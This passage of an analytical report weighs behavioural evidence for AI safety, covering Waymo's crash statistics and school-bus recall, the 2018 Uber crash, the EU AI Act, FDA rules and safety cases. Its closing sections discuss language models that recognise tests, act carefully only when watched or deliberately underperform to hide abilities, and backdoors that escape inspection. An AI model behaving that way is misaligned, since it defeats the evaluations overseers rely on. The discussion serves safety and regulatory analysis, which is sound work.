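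Waymo's researchers have published their methods in three peer-reviewed papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The crash reports are public, and Waymo provides the files needed to repeat the calculation. In a comment that Waymo (2026) published with an earlier update, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute said that the consistency across cities supported the conclusions. A favourable comment on the company's own site is weaker evidence than an independent analysis, but critics can check the peer-reviewed methods and the public data.

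The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and neither Waymo's cars nor the human drivers drove much in snow. The human drivers include people who were drunk, distracted or in old cars. Including them is reasonable for measuring how Waymo changes the present level of danger, but the comparison does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the study did not separate out sober drivers.

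Waymo's cars also make some trips empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This cannot be the main explanation for the drop in injury crashes, because crashes in which airbags opened fell by about as much, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

### The uncertainty in three crashes

A 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, implies that about 58 crashes were expected and three were observed. Two of the three probably happened in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix, based on the figures for each city.

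With so few crashes, luck could have changed the result noticeably. The Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary by chance, gives a range for the underlying average. If Waymo's cars averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance, they would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and if they averaged 0.62, they would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. These averages are about 15% and 1% of the 58 crashes expected at the human rate, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99% if the benchmark is exactly right.

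The table gives the same calculation for the two more common kinds of crash. The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

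Waymo's own intervals use a Clopper–Pearson method, which also allows for chance in the number of crashes by human drivers. This should make almost no difference, because the human records cover billions of miles. In an example based on earlier airbag data, Waymo found that its interval hardly changed once the human drivers had covered 100 million miles.

Neither interval allows for a mistake in the benchmark. If the human rate were half as high, people would have had only 29 serious crashes, and the reduction would be about 90%, with an interval of 70% to 98%. Missing police reports are another source of error, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" rather than serious until it has the report. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. Either error would change the exact percentage but still leave a large reduction.

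The result has also persisted as more data has come in. Waymo's *New Study*, which covered 56.7 million miles, reported an 85% reduction in serious crashes, though the company warned that this figure was based on a small number of events. The estimated reduction has since risen, while the distance covered has grown almost fivefold.

The evidence for single cities is much weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the distance its cars drove there. Cars no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

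### Deaths and software updates

Waymo's total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison, but its count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones. If none was fatal, the mileage would almost pass Kalra and Paddock's test. If one was, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the American rate of 1.09 that they used. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes freeways and counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

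Waymo has other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Its cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make a reduction in deaths plausible, but a simulation can include only the dangers that its designers reproduced.

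The mileage also combines many versions of the software. Waymo defends this by saying that safety researchers often pool versions of a technology and that splitting the data makes each comparison less precise. Both points are correct, but the pooled figure describes the average of past versions rather than the current version that passengers use.

In June 2026 the fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, so a release that stayed in use for a month would cover about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have between three and four serious crashes over that distance. By the rule of three, even a month without a serious crash would show only that the release's rate is below 0.18 per million miles, barely under the human rate of 0.21. A release that made the cars much more dangerous would probably show up sooner in minor crashes, but one that caused only rare, severe crashes could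 go unnoticed for months.

The published comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed the fault in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), which concerns a recall of up to 3,871 Waymo vehicles. According to the recall report, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes, began updating the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

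### Cars that passed stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to break this rule repeatedly.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form manufacturers complete when they recall a product. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, so the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

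The first event that Waymo later linked to this fault occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued. Police did not issue a citation, but Waymo's monitoring recorded the event. In October its engineers examined a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a car in Atlanta that drove around a bus while students were getting off. The regulator thought earlier incidents were highly likely, given that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

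Waymo installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, the fault had caused a public dispute in Austin. The school district there documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating when children travelled to and from school. In one case, according to the district's letter (quoted in Michigan Public, 2025), a car drove past a school bus "while the student was still in the road." Waymo refused to suspend its service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

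On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The filing listed 12 citations and no collisions. The cars had already been running the new software for more than three weeks, so the recall did not change how they drove.

The district reported another violation on 1 December, and its total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past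 the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, nearly three quarters of the company's fleet. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the recall remedy was complete. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

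The number of incidents NHTSA counted is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Austin's public list cannot explain why most of them came after the fix, because 19 of the 24 violations known by mid-January were already on it by 24 November 2025. NHTSA presumably has reports from later months, from other places or from Waymo itself.

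Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A car can also pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first known event. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suspects that many violations go unrecorded where buses have no cameras.

### What the crash record missed

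The company's monitoring, cameras on buses and reports from schools revealed this fault without anyone needing to trace a neural network. The case therefore supports behavioural evidence in general, but not the use of a good overall crash rate to judge every kind of behaviour.

The fault could not show up in the crash statistics, because no car hit anyone. If, for illustration, one illegal pass in 1,000 led to a collision, 25 passes would have about a 2.5% chance of causing one. The cars could have kept breaking the rule for a long time while the company's published record stayed excellent.

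For the same reason, the crash statistics could not show whether the repair had worked. That would require measuring the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 representative encounters without a violation, all with the repaired software. Citation counts omit the number of encounters and some of the violations.

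Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, goes further, arguing that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation. A good average, in his view, does not excuse failures in situations such a driver would handle easily. On this view, Waymo should have kept its cars away from loading school buses until it could show that the cars stopped for them reliably. This is a judgement about what the public should accept, which the crash data cannot settle. It is persuasive here because Waymo could have restricted service, as it later did on freeways.

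Koopman's comparison with human drivers is less convincing. He divides 24 violations by the roughly 200 Waymo cars in Austin to get 12%, and estimates that only about 1% of the area's human drivers were caught. But each Waymo car drives much farther than a typical private car and probably meets more school buses, so a comparison per encounter would be fairer. Koopman also quotes an Austin police official who said that about 98% of the people cited for passing a bus that semester were not cited again. Waymo's cars, by contrast, share the same software, so a fault can recur in any of them until the company fixes it.

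### The 2018 Uber crash

Waymo's account of the fault was specific enough to guide a repair, but it may not have covered every cause of the behaviour. The recall report describes cars that had stopped or were stopping and then drove on. Koopman objects that in many of the videos the cars did not visibly stop or slow down.

An earlier fatal crash shows another limit of tracing. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car recorded what its software detected and did, and the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report reconstructs the final seconds from those logs.

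The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, a built-in one-second delay kept it from braking immediately. Uber had added the delay to prevent unnecessary emergency stops.

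The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres a second. With a reaction time of half a second and ordinary braking on a dry road, it could have stopped in about 38 metres. It therefore needed to react about two seconds before reaching her, and its sensors had detected her well before that.

After Herzberg's death, investigators could therefore trace the failure step by step, although they could not tell from the logs why the software had chosen each label. The design had lacked the provision for pedestrians and included the one-second delay before the crash, but Uber had not adequately assessed the risks. A test with a dummy crossing away from a crosswalk might have exposed the problem. The safety board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's weak oversight of its operators.

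### Modular and end-to-end driving

Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash partly because the car had a modular driving system. In such a system, a perception module turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and labels. A prediction module estimates where those objects will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can read what passes between the modules, even if each module contains a neural network whose internal steps they cannot follow.

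This helps them find faults. If the imaginary driverless car passed a stopped school bus, its engineers could replay the recording and check each stage. The perception module might have failed to detect the flashing lights, the prediction module might have predicted that the bus was about to leave, or the planning module might have given too little weight to the rule about stopping. Each fault would need a different repair.

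An end-to-end system instead uses one network, or several trained together, to turn sensor readings into a driving path or into steering and braking. It learns from examples of driving and need not produce a readable list of objects. This can preserve information that a fixed list would lose, such as a small movement that suggests a pedestrian is about to step into the road, but it also removes the points where engineers could check what the system had detected.

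Engineers can still investigate such a system. They can edit the flashing lights out of a recording and see whether the planned path changes, or train a probe to test whether the network's activations contain information about them. They can also make the network output a list of objects alongside its driving commands. But the list might be correct while the commands depend on something else, much as a chatbot's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Engineers usually fix a fault by adding examples and retraining the network, and they then need to test the whole system again.

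Modular systems have a weaker form of the same problem, because a change to one module can cause a fault in the next. Waymo says the school-bus fault arose this way, when new predictions interfered with an older feature. Testing the new predictions for accuracy might have missed the fault, because it depended on how the planning software used them.

Koopman speculates that the school-bus fault followed a switch to end-to-end learning. He had predicted that such systems would perform better in ordinary driving but be harder to correct in unusual situations. The recall report neither confirms nor rules out the switch. It describes prediction and the decision to drive on as separate steps, which suggests a modular design, but engineers can describe a system that way even when they have trained its parts together.

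## What regulators and safety standards accept as evidence

Engineers and investigators could explain the Uber crash and Waymo's school-bus fault only after they happened, but regulators want good evidence before a system can do harm. The main European and American rules for medicine and driving do not require anyone to trace a neural network's reasoning, though they differ in what other evidence they require and when.

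### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include the AI in many medical devices and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients. Three of the Act's articles are most relevant to systems whose reasoning cannot be traced.

The European Commission's *Article 13*, the transparency rule, requires developers to make a high-risk system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. A deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, such as a hospital that rents the triage chatbot. The developer must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests and any known circumstances that might reduce that accuracy. The instructions must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable",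 so a system without such features could apparently still comply.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, overrule its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A doctor can do all this without knowing how a network reached its answer, but the power to overrule a system protects patients only if the doctor can tell when to use it. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians often followed a biased model even when they could see that it relied on the wrong part of an X-ray.

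*Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life but sets no minimum figure. Developers must declare the level and how they measured it. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect tampering with training data or ready-made components. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some planted faults would escape any efficient inspection, so a hospital would have to rely on prevention for those faults, including control over who trains the model.

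None of the three articles requires a trace. A court could read "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13 more strictly than developers expect, but it is unlikely to demand a full trace, because that would exclude every large neural network from uses the Act is plainly meant to regulate rather than ban.

Much depends on technical standards that are still unfinished. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a forthcoming standard called EN 18229-1 will turn the EU AI Act's oversight duties into engineering measures. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026, citing delays to such standards and to the national authorities that will enforce the Act. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the requirements will now apply from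 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, many systems will be exempt. A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An X-ray classifier that goes on sale in early 2028 could therefore stay in use for years under the existing medical-device rules alone.

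These requirements largely do not apply to cars. For most purposes, the Act does not directly cover systems that fall under a group of product laws that includes European vehicle-approval law. Lawmakers intend to add corresponding requirements to those laws "in due course".

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a program's recommendations, as Konrad and colleagues note. This helps determine whether the program counts as a medical device at all. Software that professionals can check may be exempt from device regulation, while opaque software that does the same job usually is not. The FDA therefore asks for more evidence when software is opaque, rather than refusing approval. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly,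 so neither an X-ray classifier nor the triage chatbot could qualify.

Most AI devices have reached the American market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. The evidence is largely behavioural and often comes from tests on stored data. Few of these devices have been tested in a trial comparable to MASAI.

Updates are a particular difficulty because a retrained network is in effect a new system. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the risks they might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For a pneumonia classifier, the plan might allow retraining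 on images from a new scanner, provided sensitivity stays above 90% on cases the manufacturer has not used before.

This tests the behaviour of each new version, which is statistically necessary. The fresh cases matter because a developer that tried dozens of versions on the same test set would eventually find one that passed by luck. In a related provision of European law, Article 13 requires the instructions to list any later changes that the developer had already settled at the first assessment.

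### Rules for driverless cars

In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and regulators do not approve new models before they go on sale. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if something goes wrong. Konrad and colleagues mention AV STEP, a 2025 proposal for a voluntary programme of further review.

Many other countries, including those in the European Union, use United Nations rules that require an authority to approve a type of vehicle before it is sold. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents and has the system tested on a track and in traffic. In some emergencies, such as another car cutting in, the system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could avoid.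 The UN's vehicle forum later drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that combines audits and tests with a safety case and monitoring once the system is in use.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. Koopman led the work on it. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that a manufacturer has to consider, and calls for independent assessment of the resulting case. It also calls for measurements during use that show whether the case's assumptions still hold. One such measurement could be the share of stopped school buses that a fleet passes illegally.

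UL 4600 does not specify how many miles a car must drive or how safe it must be, so somebody has to choose a target. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a limit of one death per billion miles, roughly a tenfold improvement on American drivers. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from driving alone would take three billion miles without a death, about 11 times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. The public might want cars to be safer still. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the present total, would be a disaster.

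### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Work on a safety case starts with identifying hazards. Engineers may go through each output and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or missing. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI, engineers may also need to ask the same about outputs that are lies, biased or offensive. For the triage chatbot, the worst hazard is probably telling someone with an emergency to stay at home.

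The team then makes a claim about the hazard, for example that, of the English-speaking adults in one region who need emergency care, version 3 of the chatbot tells fewer than one in 1,000 to stay home. The team divides this claim into smaller ones, finds evidence for each, and gives an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the main one. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

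| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The test messages resemble those in use | A random sample of real opening messages from the region | Patients may write differently when they know a chatbot will answer |
| The chatbot sent nobody home in 3,000 emergencies | Hospital records, checked by doctors | Some people with emergencies never reached a hospital |
| The chatbot behaves the same way in use as in tests | A probe for signs that the model has recognised a test | The probe may miss some of those signs |
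| Nothing important changes after approval | Frozen weights and monthly checks of new cases | A new disease spreads, or different people start using the service |

Behavioural results provide most of the evidence. If the system handles 3,000 emergencies without a mistake, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its error rate on emergencies is within the limit of one in 1,000. If one message in 50 describes an emergency, the team will need about 150,000 messages to find 3,000 emergencies.

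Internal inspection is used mainly in the third row, because outputs alone cannot show whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Inspection can also supply defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. If researchers found that the chatbot relied heavily on the words "chest pain", the team would need extra tests on people having heart attacks without chest pain.

When reviewers find a defeater, the team can collect more evidence, narrow the claim or add a safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer safeguards when a component is opaque. Their argument would assume little or nothing about the network's reliability and rely on simpler "guards" around it, which engineers can understand and check. The hospital could add a short program that displays the emergency number whenever a message contains a warning sign from a fixed list, whatever the chatbot advises. The case would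 still depend on the network for patients who describe their symptoms in other words, because the program would recognize "crushing chest pain" but miss a message saying that an elephant is sitting on the patient.

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a strong case should be indefeasible, meaning roughly that no new information would overturn it. That is a high standard for the chatbot's case to meet. If reviewers were 90% sure of each of the four smaller claims, and their doubts were independent, they should be only about 66% sure that all four were true. More test messages would add support for the second claim but little for the third.

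Developers of general-purpose models have begun to adopt safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce them and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

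By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and then to release. These safety cases address the dangers of training and releasing a powerful model, so they would not show a hospital that the model gives safe medical advice. The hospital would need a separate case for triage and would probably depend on the developer for any evidence about the model's internal workings.

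### Validation instead of explanation

Some legal scholars want regulators to rely openly on evidence about outputs. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue in *Beyond Explainability* that validation, meaning ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, should become central to regulation. They point out that a poor explanation can be worse than none, because it can make people trust a wrong recommendation.

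They classify systems by whether a system is valid and whether people can explain it. A simple model that predicts warehouse stock levels may be both valid and explainable. A deep network may be valid but opaque, and they would accept an opaque diagnostic tool if it had been properly validated. They would keep an explainable system out of high-stakes use until it had passed enough tests, and might ban one that is neither valid nor explainable. Their proposals include testing before and after release, independent auditors, publicly funded test data and strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm a failure causes even if they were not careless.

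The classification is helpful once somebody knows which systems are valid, but that is hard to find out. The pneumonia network that performed best at its training hospitals performed worst in Indiana, and researchers noticed the dangerous pattern for asthma only by reading a model. Explanations can thus be part of validation rather than an alternative to it. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel partly acknowledge this. They warn that validation must not be used to justify opacity, want developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable, and leave the limits of validation in changing systems to future research.

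### Licensing AI as societies license surgeons

Konrad and colleagues make a related argument in *The Open-Box Fallacy*. They agree that knowledge of a model's internals is useful evidence, but they consider it a fallacy to make that knowledge the deciding condition for using the model.

One reason Konrad and colleagues give is that AI is often good at one task and poor at a similar one. In a field experiment with management consultants, AI improved work on many tasks, but on one complex problem the consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution. Konrad and colleagues conclude that permission should cover a particular use of a model, not the model in general.

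Their other main reason is that societies already authorise experts whose thinking nobody can trace. A surgeon gets a licence by passing exams and practising under supervision, without having to explain how her own mind works. Afterwards, the authorities can monitor her results, patients can sue her and a medical board can withdraw her licence. This argument goes further than the charge of a double standard because it describes the institutions that make it reasonable to trust an opaque expert.

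Konrad and colleagues also cite the triage experiment by Basu and colleagues as evidence that finding information inside a model does not ensure that anyone can correct its answers.

They propose six conditions for high-stakes uses and rate existing American regimes on each. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements.

| Condition | Problem it addresses | Medicine | Autonomous systems |
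|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for a defined use | Ability varies between similar tasks | High | Medium |
| Independent checks | Developers' own evidence may be incomplete | High | Medium |
| Monitoring | Performance can change after release | Low | High |
| Accountability | Somebody has to answer for harm | High | Medium |
| A way to challenge decisions | The people affected notice errors that evaluators miss | Medium | Low |
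| A way to withdraw permission | New evidence may change the verdict | Medium | Medium |

A system has to meet every condition. If the triage chatbot met five of the six, its average would be 83%, but Konrad and colleagues would still withhold permission, because good exam results cannot make up for missing monitoring. Most of the AI devices in the review of FDA documents would have failed under this rule because their documents described no surveillance study.

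The conditions establish who should check a system and who should act, but not how much evidence is enough. Each one counts as either present or absent, so a hospital that tested 300 cases might get the same mark as one that tested 30,000. The high rating for monitoring in driving also looks generous, because it rests largely on crash reports, which would not include the times Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone.

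The comparison with surgeons is weakest where a model can recognise a test. A surgeon may take more care when examiners are watching, but she cannot demonstrate a skill she lacks. A language model might be careful only during tests, or deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability. A surgeon also has a personal reason to behave well when nobody is watching, because she could lose her licence. The penalty for a chatbot's fault falls on the developer or the hospital, which may not know the fault exists.

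Konrad and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that models that recognise tests can undermine both empirical checks and human judgement, and they recommend several independent groups of evaluators who publish their disagreements. This would help if the model failed to recognise some of the groups' tests, but if it recognised them all, the evaluators might all reach the same mistaken verdict. Konrad and colleagues reply that there would at least be a record to examine afterwards.

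They also accept that internal inspection is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal, as it may be for detecting deceptive goals. This is a larger concession than they suggest, because none of their six conditions specifically calls for inspection. A model's ability to recognise tests weakens monitoring the least of the six, but Konrad and colleagues rate monitoring as low in medicine, where the triage chatbot would be used.
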